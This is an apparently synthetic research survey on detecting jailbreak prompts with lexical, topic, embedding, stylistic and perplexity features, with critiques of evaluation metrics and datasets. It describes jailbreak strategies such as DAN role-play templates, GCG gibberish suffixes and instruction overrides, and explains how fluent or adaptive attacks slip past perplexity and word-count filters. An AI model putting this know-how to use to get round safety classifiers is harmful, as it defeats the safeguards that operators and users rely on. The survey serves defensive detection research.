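# Semantic and Stylistic Features for Detecting Jailbreak Prompts, and How Well They Withstand Rewording

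## Jailbreak prompts, detectors and the features they use

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak prompt is a text written to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. Jailbreak detection tries to catch these prompts before the model answers. A detector is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, and it works from measurable properties of the prompt. Researchers usually call a property semantic if it concerns the prompt's meaning and stylistic if it concerns how the prompt is written. The difference matters because anyone can reword a prompt, which may defeat a detector that depends on particular words but in principle should not defeat one that depends on meaning.

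### Jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injections

Someone who simply asks a chatbot how to build a weapon has written a harmful request, not a jailbreak. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, puts the difference as a formula. Take a harmful prompt P that the model would normally refuse, and apply some transformation T to it:

jailbreak prompt = T(P)

The jailbreak succeeds if the model's response to T(P) fulfills the intent of P. A judge therefore compares the response with the original request P and ignores T(P), because T may have greatly changed the request's surface form. A detector has only T(P), without the original request or the response.

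Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 plain harmful requests to eight openly downloadable models, then sent the same requests again after applying known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The models gave unsafe answers even to some of the plain requests, so "would normally refuse" describes only a tendency.

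Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking. An application built on a language model usually puts its own instructions (the system prompt) in front of outside text, and the model receives both as one string. Prompt injection exploits this arrangement. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an injection direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when the attacker plants text in a web page or document that the model will read later. An e-mail with a hidden order to forward the inbox is an injection, even though it may contain nothing that safety training covers. In the same taxonomy, a jailbreak targets the restrictions on what the model may output. The two attacks overlap when, for example, a jailbreak works by overriding the system prompt.

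The software developer Willison (2024) complained that people constantly confuse the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", and research papers also differ in how they label the two. *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives them separate labels, while *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) pools them in one adversarial class. Much of the evidence on detecting jailbreaks comes from datasets that pool the two, or from work on injections alone.

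### Where a detector sits

Detectors usually act as a gateway in front of the target model. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a detector of this kind as receiving one input string, computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. The gateway blocks inputs that score above the threshold and passes the rest to the model unchanged. The detector has no access to the model's output and keeps no information from earlier requests.

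A detector can miss an attack (a false negative) or block a legitimate user's prompt (a false positive). False positives are more harmful than they may seem, because a user can often persuade a model to reverse a mistaken refusal, but a blocked prompt never reaches the model. An attack that evades the detector may still be refused by the model, so figures for evading a detector don't measure how often the model is jailbroken.

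Production systems are often more elaborate. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, put one classifier on the input and another on the output, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on 5,000 conversations sampled from real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a low-compute probe to score the traffic and pass about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The whole system refuses 0.05% of production queries. Both designs use the model's responses as well as the prompts, so they have more information than a detector that uses only the prompt.

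### From a prompt to a list of numbers

A simple classifier takes a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, as input rather than raw text. The families of features differ in how they turn text into that vector.

**Lexical features** count words. The commonest scheme is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. For a term t in a text d, drawn from a collection of N texts,

tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / df(t))

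where tf(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in d, and df(t) is the number of texts that contain t at all. Suppose that "instructions" appears twice in a prompt and occurs in 100 of 1,000 collected prompts. Its weight is 2 × log(10), or about 4.6 with natural logarithms. A word that occurs in every prompt gets log(1), which is zero. Many variants damp the raw count or smooth the logarithm. The result is what Schütze (2008), in *Scoring, Term Weighting, The Vector Space Model*, teaches as the vector space model: one coordinate per term, most of them zero. Short phrases can have coordinates too. The vector holds no information that two different words mean similar things, so "doctor" and "physician" are as far apart as "doctor" and "gravel".

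**Topic models** group words that tend to occur together. The best known is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which imagines that every text arose by a random process. Geiger and Park (2024), in *On the Connection Between Non-negative Matrix Factorization and Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, set out the steps:

1. For each text d, draw a set of topic proportions h(k, d), one for each of K topics, from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over lists of shares that add up to one).
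2. For each word position in the text, pick topic k with probability h(k, d).
3. Pick the word v with probability w(v, k), the share of that word in topic k.

Given the proportions, the chance that any one position in text d holds the word v is then a mixture:

p(v | d) = Σₖ w(v, k) × h(k, d)

If a prompt is 70% a "fiction" topic and 30% a "chemistry" topic, and "character" makes up 2% of the first and 0.1% of the second, the probability that a given word in the prompt is "character" is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0143. Real texts are not written by drawing words from topics, but the fitting algorithm treats them as if they were. It ignores word order and looks for the topics and proportions that best account for the observed word counts, using an approximation because the exact calculation is intractable. A detector then uses the proportions of the K topics as its features. The researcher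 chooses K in advance and also names the topics, since the model produces only lists of word probabilities.

**Embeddings** come from a neural network trained so that texts with similar meaning get similar vectors. Their coordinates, often several hundred of them, have no individual interpretation. The standard way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

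The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching coordinates, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. A detector can compare each new prompt's vector with those of known attacks and flag close matches, as one component of Rao and colleagues' system does, or it can pass the whole vector to a classifier.

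**Stylistic features** are measurements of how someone wrote a text. A small style vector might look like this:

s = (words per sentence, punctuation marks per character, share of function words, distinct words / total words)

Function words are words such as "the", "of" and "you", which hold sentences together and carry little information about the subject. The measures in a style vector come in different units, so it is common to standardize each one by subtracting its average over a reference collection and dividing by its standard deviation. A prompt with 25 words per sentence, in a collection that averages 15 with a standard deviation of 5, gets a value of 2. A style vector measures the prompt's own style, which is different from "style injection", an attack technique listed by NIST in which the attacker tells the model to answer in a certain style.

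**Structural signals** are hand-written rules that each fire on one explicit attack pattern. In Akinrele and Gowda's scheme, for example, trying to override earlier instructions adds 3.6 points to a prompt's score, and trying to give the model a new role adds 1.2. An operator can see which rule fired and why, which isn't possible with embeddings.

### Turning the numbers into a score

Logistic regression is the simplest common classifier for such vectors. It gives every feature x a weight w, adds up the products together with a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

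z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Training picks the weights that make the known labels of the training prompts most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. In the sentence-length example, a detector with b = −2 and a weight of 1.5 on that one feature would give the prompt z = −2 + 1.5 × 2 = 1 and p = 0.73. Whether the detector blocks the prompt depends on the threshold. A linear support vector machine, another common choice, computes the same kind of weighted sum but fits the weights differently and normally outputs only which side of the boundary a prompt falls on.

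Because the sum is simple, one can see what such a detector has learned by reading its weights. Shire and Kim did this for a TF-IDF model trained on prompt injections and found weights between 4.06 and 5.88 for words like "system", "disregard", "instructions" and "hidden". A harmless request for help writing a system prompt that resists role hijacking scored 0.850, and a question about why a certain override phrase is risky scored 0.717. Both scores were above the tuned threshold of 0.518, so the detector would have blocked both prompts. Benign prompts like these, which contain many words typical of attacks, are called hard negatives.

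The highest weights in that model belonged to "and", "the" and "you". These are function words, so a detector built from lexical features had also picked up something stylistic. How much these words moved the score is less clear, since very common words tend to have low TF-IDF values. The lexical and stylistic families therefore overlap, and a result for "lexical features" may reflect style as well as vocabulary.

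### Two senses of "semantic"

The word "semantic" is harder to define because a jailbreak prompt has two kinds of content. One is the subject, such as fraud, weapons or self-harm. The other is the strategy meant to get the model to answer, such as role-play or an order to ignore earlier instructions. Maple and colleagues treat these as independent dimensions, which they call hazard and attack. A request about fraud can be written as a scene in a play or as a fake command from an administrator, and the same scene can instead contain a request about weapons or a harmless one about gardening.

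A harmless question in a jailbreak wrapper, as in the gardening case, could be labeled either an attack or benign. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 moderation systems and detectors, labels it benign. On such prompts, the dedicated detectors had a median false-positive rate of 50.4%, against 14.2% for general-purpose language models simply asked to judge harm. The researchers conclude that the dedicated detectors react to adversarial form and not to harmful intent. That seems right, but what counts as a false positive depends partly on the labeling choice, since a detector trained to recognize the jailbreak strategy is doing what it was trained to do when it flags these prompts. Also, in one of the datasets, all the benign prompts wrap a single sentence.

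Target models may do something similar. Three of the larger models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreak versions than to the plain requests. One explanation they consider is that these models refuse because the prompt looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for.

None of the feature families is designed to separate a prompt's subject from its strategy. An LDA topic groups words that occur together, which may be the vocabulary of chemistry or of role-play. An embedding mixes subject and strategy, and probably style too. Waibl and colleagues found indirect evidence for this. In their first run, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful requests, well ahead of every other system. However, an uncensored Mistral model had written the synthetic part of the test set. After a different model paraphrased the 380 synthetic requests, the score fell to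 94%, while no other system's score changed materially. The researchers attribute the drop to an authorial fingerprint that related models can detect. This evidence comes from one language model on one test set, not from an embedding detector, but it gives reason to doubt that a neural representation holds only meaning.

Authors also use "semantic" for different methods. Rao and colleagues call TF-IDF with a linear classifier semantic, while Akinrele and Gowda call TF-IDF lexical and reserve "semantic" for embeddings. Rao and colleagues' label has some basis because their system removes punctuation and common function words, leaving mostly content words, but it still works by counting words. In the rest of this report, we call TF-IDF lexical regardless of preprocessing and refer to embeddings and topic models by name. We also use "subject" and "strategy" as separate terms, since "semantic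 content" conflates the two.

### Measuring a detector

Every prompt in a test falls into one of four groups: attacks the detector flags (true positives, TP), attacks it misses (false negatives, FN), benign prompts it flags (false positives, FP) and benign prompts it passes (true negatives, TN). The usual measures are ratios of these groups' counts.

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks.
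- Recall, or detection rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks that the detector catches.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign prompts that it flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 computes this once with attacks as the class to find and once with benign prompts, and averages the two, so that the larger class does not swamp the smaller.

It helps to check which class an author counts as positive. Rao and colleagues count benign prompts as positive, so what they report as specificity is what most others would call recall.

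Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a detector with a low false-positive rate can flag more benign prompts than attacks. If 10,000 prompts include 10 attacks, a detector that catches half of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% flags 5 attacks and about 100 benign prompts.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Benign prompts | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

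The detector catches 5 attacks and raises about 100 false alarms, so its precision is 5/105, or just under 5%. Its accuracy is nearly 99%, which sounds excellent until one notices that a detector that never flags anything would score 99.9%. On a balanced test set of 5,000 attacks and 5,000 benign prompts, the same detector would have a precision of 98%. Nothing about it has changed except the company it keeps. In general, if a share π of all prompts are attacks, r is the recall and f the false-positive rate,

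precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When π is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so even perfect recall would raise the example's precision to only about 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 33%.

The precision of real detectors also collapses when attacks are rare. The strongest model that Shire and Kim trained has a precision of 0.893 when one prompt in ten is an attack and 0.070 when one in a thousand is. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example for defenses against deception. A defense that stops 90% of attacks and disturbs 1% of legitimate interactions has a precision of 47.6% if one interaction in a hundred is an attack. To keep about the same precision when attacks are ten times rarer, it can disturb only 0.1% of legitimate interactions.

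ROC-AUC does not depend on the share of attacks in the traffic. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the AUC is the area under it. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.879 that raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, with 2% attacks and a threshold set for high recall. That detector judged records of what AI agents had done, not single prompts, but the same arithmetic applies. Its precision at that threshold ranged from 0.117 against ordinary benign cases to 0.039 against hard negatives alone, so a precision figure means little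 without a description of the benign cases.

For these reasons, many researchers now report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. They set the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 1% of benign prompts, and then measure the share of attacks it catches. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses a false-positive rate as low as 0.1% because benign prompts far outnumber jailbreaks. Akinrele and Gowda report results at 1%, 5% and 10%.

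This measure needs many benign test prompts to be reliable. One of the test sets that Akinrele and Gowda use has only 40, so a single false alarm is already 2.5% and a 1% limit in effect allows none. The choice of threshold can also make a detector look better than it is. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, sets the 1% threshold on the same benign texts that it uses for the evaluation, and acknowledges that this favors the detectors. An operator has to set the threshold before the traffic arrives, and a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on last month's prompts may give a different rate on today's.

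## What collections of real jailbreak prompts look like

Several researchers have compared jailbreak prompts with ordinary ones without building a detector. They measured length, vocabulary, topics and position in an embedding space. Most found differences, but not always the same ones, partly because they got their prompts from different sources.

### The first large collection

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of jailbreak prompts shared online. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. Of these, 1,405 (9.3%) were jailbreak prompts. A prompt counted as a jailbreak if its poster had tagged it as one or if it came from a forum or site devoted to jailbreaks, so the labels came mostly from users. As a check,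 three people independently labeled 400 of the prompts and agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement), so people can usually recognize a jailbreak prompt when they read one.

Many of these prompts are reusable templates to which the user adds a question. Shen and colleagues supplied the forbidden questions themselves when they tested some of the prompts on language models. In terms of the formula T(P), the collection has many examples of T but few of P, so it is better evidence of the strategies people use than of the subjects they ask about.

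The jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), 1.5 times the length of the ordinary ones. This is unsurprising, since a typical template sets up a character or a fictional world, lists rules for it and often combines several strategies. The researchers also linked prompts with similar wording, measured by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, and found 131 groups. In the eleven largest groups, average length ranged from 328 to 1,122 tokens. The shortest of these groups had a lower average than the ordinary prompts, which averaged roughly 370 tokens, so a detector that flagged long prompts would miss much of that group.

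The groups also show that many of the 1,405 prompts are edited copies of successful templates, which users spread from site to site. In several groups, the words with the highest TF-IDF weights include the names of invented characters, such as DAN, short for "do anything now". A detector trained on word counts could learn these names and catch many copies while learning little about the strategy the copies share.

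### Harmless neighbors on the embedding map

To see whether jailbreak prompts differ in meaning from ordinary ones, Shen and colleagues computed an embedding of 384 numbers for each prompt. They then mapped the embeddings in two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep nearby points together. Most jailbreak prompts landed near ordinary prompts about games, players and stories. The researchers read these ordinary prompts and found that many ask ChatGPT to play a virtual character, which is also a common jailbreak strategy.

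This is a problem for detectors that rely on meaning, such as one that flags prompts by their cosine similarity to known attacks. If a new jailbreak scores 0.80 and a harmless request to play a fantasy innkeeper scores 0.82, any threshold low enough to catch the jailbreak also blocks the harmless request. Waibl and colleagues found high false-positive rates for harmless questions in jailbreak wrappers, which looks like the same problem.

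However, two groups that overlap on a flat map may still be separable in the full space, just as two balls at different heights can cast the same shadow. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, drew similar maps of 467,057 prompts, 24% of them malicious, using three embedding models and three ways of reducing the dimensions. None of the maps clearly separated malicious from benign prompts, but the two axes of the simplest maps capture only about a quarter of the variation in the vectors. The best classifier they trained on the full vectors reached a ROC-AUC of 0.764, and logistic regression, which can draw only a flat boundary, reached 0.637 on the same embeddings. So the vectors contain useful information that the maps lose, though far from enough for clean separation. Their data is mainly prompt injection, so the figures may not carry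 over to jailbreaks.

### Strategy, subject and style

An embedding map shows which prompts are close together but not why. Topic models and automatic feature discovery can help explain why, because their output can be put into words.

Hussain, Zhao and Vincent (2025), in *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*, used a topic model to sort jailbreak prompts by type. They had GPT-3.5 write the prompts instead of collecting them from real users, and kept 109 that got the model to produce misinformation on one of three themes: that COVID-19 vaccines cause mpox, that colloidal silver is safe for babies and pregnant women, or that the pandemic was a hoax. They fitted LDA models with between 2 and 10 topics and chose the one with the lowest log-perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the words). They then manually named the topics and assigned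 each prompt to a type.

This produced nine attack types. In the largest, 32 prompts ask the model to imagine an alternate reality or take another perspective. The next largest types use appeals to peer-reviewed sources and experts (16 prompts), supposed leaked documents (15) and hidden truths (12). Most of the nine types describe a strategy, but "Health Effects and Responses" mainly describes a subject. The type on conspiracies and political control describes both, because the claim that the pandemic was a hoax is itself a conspiracy theory.

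These results don't show that LDA can find strategies by itself. Before fitting the model, the researchers removed a custom list of words such as "vaccine" and "silver", which makes the topics depend less on the prompts' subject matter. Several words on that list, including "hoax" and "infants", still appear among the topics' keywords. The topics also overlap, with "imagine" a keyword in five of the ten topics listed in the appendix. The researchers apparently merged two of the ten to arrive at nine types. They had also told GPT-3.5 to focus on imaginary scenarios and alternate identities, and unsurprisingly the largest type consists of these.

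Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, let language models propose the features. They used WildJailbreak, which combines human tactics with machine-written text, a mix that matters for the result. According to *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the dataset's creators took about 16,850 user prompts from two large public chat logs and had GPT-4 list the jailbreak tactics in each. This gave 5,688 distinct tactics, with about six in an average prompt. Mixtral and GPT-4 then rewrote synthetic harmful requests using two to seven tactics at a time.

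Bravansky and colleagues took 1,000 of these jailbreak prompts and proceeded in three steps:

1. GPT-4o compared each prompt with five others and proposed five short statements about what set it apart, for example that it uses a role-playing narrative.
2. The researchers grouped similar statements and kept one from each group. GPT-4o marked every statement as true or false for every prompt, and the researchers dropped those that were true of fewer than 5%.
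3. A smaller model, Mistral 7B, measured how well the true statements helped it predict the text of each prompt. An algorithm added statements one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most.

The third step uses perplexity. For a text x of T tokens and a set of features φ, it is

PPL(x | φ) = exp(−(1/T) × Σₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens, φ))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The algorithm minimizes the average over all prompts, so short and long prompts count equally.

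The procedure produced 50 features. Roughly thirty describe a strategy, nearly twenty describe style or form, and only one, medical conditions, plainly describes a subject. Some could count as either strategy or style. Coded language, for example, is both a way of writing and a way of hiding a request.

| | Attack types in Hussain and colleagues' audit | Features in Bravansky and colleagues' study |
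|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Alternate realities, leaked documents, hidden truths, appeals to experts or governments | Role-play, fictional worlds, research framing, threats, claims that the usual rules do not apply |
| Subject | Health effects; conspiracies, in part | Medical conditions |
| Style | None | First-person or second-person narration, monologue, humor, hyperbole, structured format |

Almost none of the features describe a prompt's subject, largely because of the method. Mistral received the original harmful request along with the features. The request already shows the subject, so a statement such as "this prompt is about fraud" could hardly improve Mistral's predictions. The 5% rule also makes narrow subjects less likely to appear, because the requests cover 13 categories of risk.

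The 50 features seem to capture much of what makes these prompts work. When the researchers had a model write new jailbreaks from the top 20 features, the attack success rate on GPT-4o was 71.1%, compared with 69.2% for jailbreaks written from 500 groups of the original tactics. They also built a separate list of 20 features from prompts that one Llama model had not refused. Several of these features concern safety, harmlessness or positive language, so a detector that treated such language as a sign of good intent could misclassify jailbreaks.

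But a feature that is common in jailbreaks isn't necessarily useful for detecting them. Bravansky and colleagues had no benign prompts for comparison, and their features capture how jailbreak prompts differ from one another. This is why the list contains opposites, such as using coded language and lacking it. WildJailbreak also has 78,706 harmless prompts, made by applying the same rewriting process to harmless requests. Role-play and fictional worlds should be about as common in these as in the harmful ones. A detector that relied on strategy features could then tell jailbreaks from plain requests, but would struggle to tell them from rewritten harmless requests.

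### The missing test of topic models

A researcher could easily test whether topics help a detector by training the same classifier separately on topic proportions, TF-IDF features and embeddings, then comparing the results. No published study appears to report such a comparison for jailbreak prompts. Hussain and colleagues trained classifiers on TF-IDF features, but to recognize misinformation in the models' answers.

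Other work uses topic models only to describe chat logs. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) finds 29 topics in a log of a million conversations. BERTopic clusters embeddings and labels each cluster with its characteristic words. Prakash (2026), in *Monitoring LLM Safety with BERTopic*, proposes using it to map safety failures so that staff can track how they change over time. This could help an operator notice a new kind of attack, but it doesn't determine whether a particular prompt should be blocked.

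The missing experiment has a precedent in web security. *LookAhead* (2015), which predicts the reputation of websites, uses the LDA topic proportions of a page's text as classifier features and warns that an adversary could exploit them. The same concern applies to prompts, because whoever writes a prompt controls its mix of words.

### Differences that come from the collection

The finding that jailbreak prompts are longer does not hold in every collection. Hussain and colleagues compared 96 of their jailbreak prompts with 96 messages on the same health topics from WildChat, a log of real conversations with ChatGPT. The jailbreak prompts were much shorter, with an average length of 938 against 2,556. They also had less punctuation (an average of 10 marks against 87) and a more varied vocabulary, with a ratio of distinct words to total words of 0.81 against 0.64. Part of the vocabulary gap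 is probably due to length, because longer texts repeat more words. Length does not fully explain the punctuation gap, because the jailbreak prompts had only about a third as many marks relative to their length.

How the researchers assembled the two samples could explain much of this. A single model wrote all the jailbreak prompts, and their average length hardly varied from topic to topic. The WildChat messages came from a keyword search, which also finds texts that mention COVID-19 only in passing. Phrases such as "music preferences" and "supply chains" stood out in that sample, so some messages were probably long documents on other subjects rather than health questions.

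A third study found almost no difference. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, drew a sample of about 104,000 from 2.2 million conversations and compared jailbreaks with normal chats on 12 measures of complexity. They report Cliff's delta, which for two groups X and Y is

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

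A δ of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 means that the groups do not overlap. Successful jailbreaks and normal chats differed most in length (δ = 0.20). Since ROC-AUC equals (1 + δ)/2, a detector using length alone would reach an AUC of 0.60, not much better than guessing. The next largest difference was in vocabulary, which was slightly less varied in the jailbreaks (δ = −0.18).

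Creo and colleagues found that toxic conversations are about as complex as other conversations. This is little evidence for their conclusion that there is a practical ceiling on how complex human-written jailbreaks get, because their labels don't reliably identify jailbreak prompts in the sense of T(P). They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if automatic scores rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic, regardless of what the user intended. By this rule, a user who trades insults with a chatbot has jailbroken it, while a long, polite and effective jailbreak template can count as a normal chat.

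| Study | How a prompt came to count as a jailbreak | Comparison group | Length of jailbreaks | Vocabulary of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Mostly users' tags, or a source devoted to jailbreaks | Other shared prompts | 1.5 times as long | Not compared |
| Hussain and colleagues | GPT-3.5 wrote it and it worked | Real chats matching health keywords | Less than half as long | More varied |
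| Creo and colleagues | Toxic messages from user and model | Chats without toxic user messages | Slightly longer | Slightly less varied |

Collections can differ from each other more than jailbreaks differ from normal chats. Two of Creo and colleagues' datasets come from the same hacker community, which gathered them at successive DEF CON conferences. The length difference between them was δ = −0.45, more than twice as large as the one between successful jailbreaks and normal chats.

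Shen and colleagues' collection has a similar weakness. About 89% of its ordinary prompts come from two websites, AIPRM and FlowGPT, which supplied only 31% of the jailbreak prompts. Another five sources contributed only jailbreak prompts, 573 in total, or 41% of all the jailbreak prompts. A classifier trained on this collection could therefore do well by learning how people write on each site. Differences between sources may also explain the reported growth in prompt length over 2023. Shen and colleagues note that the peaks in length coincide with updates to ChatGPT, but jailbreak sharing also moved from Reddit and Discord to websites that year. Two of the large groups of jailbreak prompts appeared only on FlowGPT, both after mid-May, and their prompts average 588 and 1,050 tokens.

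WildJailbreak largely avoids this problem, because the same models produced its harmful and harmless prompts by the same process. But both kinds also reflect those models' writing styles, so a feature such as hyperbole may come from Mixtral or GPT-4 rather than from the people who invented the tactics. A fairer test with human-written prompts would compare jailbreak prompts with others from the same site and the same months. In Shen and colleagues' data, FlowGPT alone has 405 jailbreak prompts and 8,349 others, which should be enough to check whether the difference in length remains.

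## Detectors built on one kind of feature

Some of the earliest jailbreak detectors used only a prompt's perplexity and length. Other detectors count words or use embeddings, and one recent system has language models rate a message's tone and relevance. Most of these detectors score well in their own tests, often because of how the researchers chose the attacks and the benign prompts.

### Perplexity and length

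GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack published in 2023, searches for a string of tokens that makes a model answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. The resulting suffixes usually look like gibberish and are hard for language models to predict, so they have high perplexity, the measure that Bravansky and colleagues used to choose features. A detector computes perplexity from the prompt alone, without added features. Suppose a request has 20 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 1/20. Its perplexity is 20. If a 20-token suffix follows, and each of its tokens has a probability of 1/50,000, as in a random draw from a vocabulary of 50,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt rises to √(20 × 50,000) = 1,000.

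Real suffixes give similar values. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) generated about 1,400 GCG prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small, old language model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000.

The simplest detector flags every prompt above a certain perplexity. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of plain harmful requests, so that none of them would be flagged. At most 1% of the GCG prompts got through. Averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short stretch of odd text, so they also tested a version that checks the text in windows of 10 tokens, which let none through. When they designed attacks to evade the filter, almost all the attacks passed the whole-prompt version, but only about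 20% passed the windowed one.

False alarms are the main drawback. On ordinary instructions, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of prompts on average and the windowed one 8.9%. The maximum was 16%, with one of the five models used to compute perplexity. Jain and colleagues consider these rates too high to block flagged prompts outright and suggest passing them to other defenses. The threshold probably contributed, since it came from plain English requests, which are more uniform than what people usually type. Alon and Kamfonas found that code, mathematics, misspellings and non-English words all raise perplexity, especially in prompts of only a few words. Some benign prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks.

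Length helps here. A GCG prompt contains a full request plus a suffix, while many of the strangest benign prompts are very short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained LightGBM, an algorithm that combines many small decision trees, on just perplexity and length. The benign data came to about 175,000 prompts. They tuned the detector for F2, a relative of F1 that gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

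The two-feature detector reached an F2 of 94.2% on the test set, against 87.2% for the best threshold on perplexity alone. It caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which were too few to lower the overall score much. Total recall was 355/382, or 93%, which together with the F2 score implies a precision above 99%.

Perplexity detectors miss role-play stories and fake research briefs because these are ordinary prose, and a language model predicts their words about as well as those of any other prompt. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the detector would then flag ordinary prose too. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity detector at five thresholds on 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts, 346 of which had succeeded, and the detector flagged none of them at any threshold. The paper calls this a failure of deployment, not design,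 since the detector does work on the attacks it was built for. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well on an indirect injection attack that produces unreadable text but poorly on one that produces readable text. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* refines the method by scoring individual tokens, but it still looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability.

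NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, a guide to the company's guardrail software, describes two rules of this kind. One computes the perplexity of the beginning and end of a prompt and catches 49 of 50 GCG attacks. Its threshold is the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, so it catches 49 by construction. The false-positive rate of 0.04% is more informative.

The other rule divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values. It therefore flags prompts that are long and easy to predict, as many human-written jailbreaks are, although the guide says that jailbreaks typically have higher perplexity. The median value is 47.3 for jailbreaks and 2.4 for other prompts, but at the default threshold the rule catches only 31% of jailbreaks and flags 7.4% of other prompts. If one prompt in a hundred were a jailbreak, about 4% of the prompts it flagged would be jailbreaks.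 The false positives include many texts that resemble system prompts, which are also long and fluent.

### Word counts

A detector that counts words can catch fluent jailbreaks if their vocabulary is distinctive. Akinrele and Gowda note that TF-IDF should pick up explicit attempts to override instructions and widely copied role-play templates, though it cannot use context.

Rao and colleagues built their TF-IDF detector from a corpus of 30,937 prompts, of which 18,701 were jailbreaks, 2,100 prompt injections and 10,136 benign. They used more than 28,000 for training, so the test set had only a little over 2,000. Each prompt goes through the same steps:

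1. The system puts the text into lower case, replaces emoji with their names and removes punctuation.
2. It drops common function words and reduces the remaining words to their dictionary form.
3. It computes TF-IDF weights for single words and short phrases.
4. A linear support vector machine labels the prompt as benign, jailbreak or injection, and the system blocks the last two.

The detector was 93.4% accurate. It blocked 96.5% of attacks, but also 13% of benign prompts. The paper calls the 96.5% figure specificity because it treats benign prompts as the positive class. At one point, it wrongly cites this figure as evidence that the detector rarely blocks benign prompts.

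The 13% is also probably an underestimate for real traffic. The researchers reviewed the benign prompts by hand and removed any that could plausibly resemble attacks, so the test has few or no hard negatives, the kind of prompt on which Shire and Kim's TF-IDF model raised false alarms.

The baseline makes the detector look better than it is. Rao and colleagues compare it with Google's guard model ShieldGemma, which was 35.1% accurate. About two thirds of the test prompts were attacks, so a program that blocked everything would have been 67% accurate. ShieldGemma blocked only 4.6% of the attacks. It judges whether a text breaks a safety policy, and an attempt to override a system prompt often doesn't break one.

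The researchers also report that no attack succeeded when they combined the detector with two other components. This is weak evidence of the detector's effectiveness, because the target model resisted most attacks anyway. With only the other two components active, 719 attacks reached the model and 15 succeeded, about 2%. With the word-count detector added, 51 attacks reached the model, and about one would be expected to succeed at the same rate.

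*The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) uses a similar classifier to detect prompt injections, which it defines broadly enough to include role-play jailbreaks. Its features are sequences of three to five characters instead of words. After seeing malicious and benign embeddings overlap in Ayub and Majumdar's maps, Corll wondered whether the problem lay in the embeddings and the data. If attacks in a training set are mostly long English texts and benign prompts are mostly short multilingual ones, a classifier can do well by learning length and language. Corll therefore sorted the prompts by attack type and language, and matched the attacks in each group with benign prompts of similar format, topic and length.

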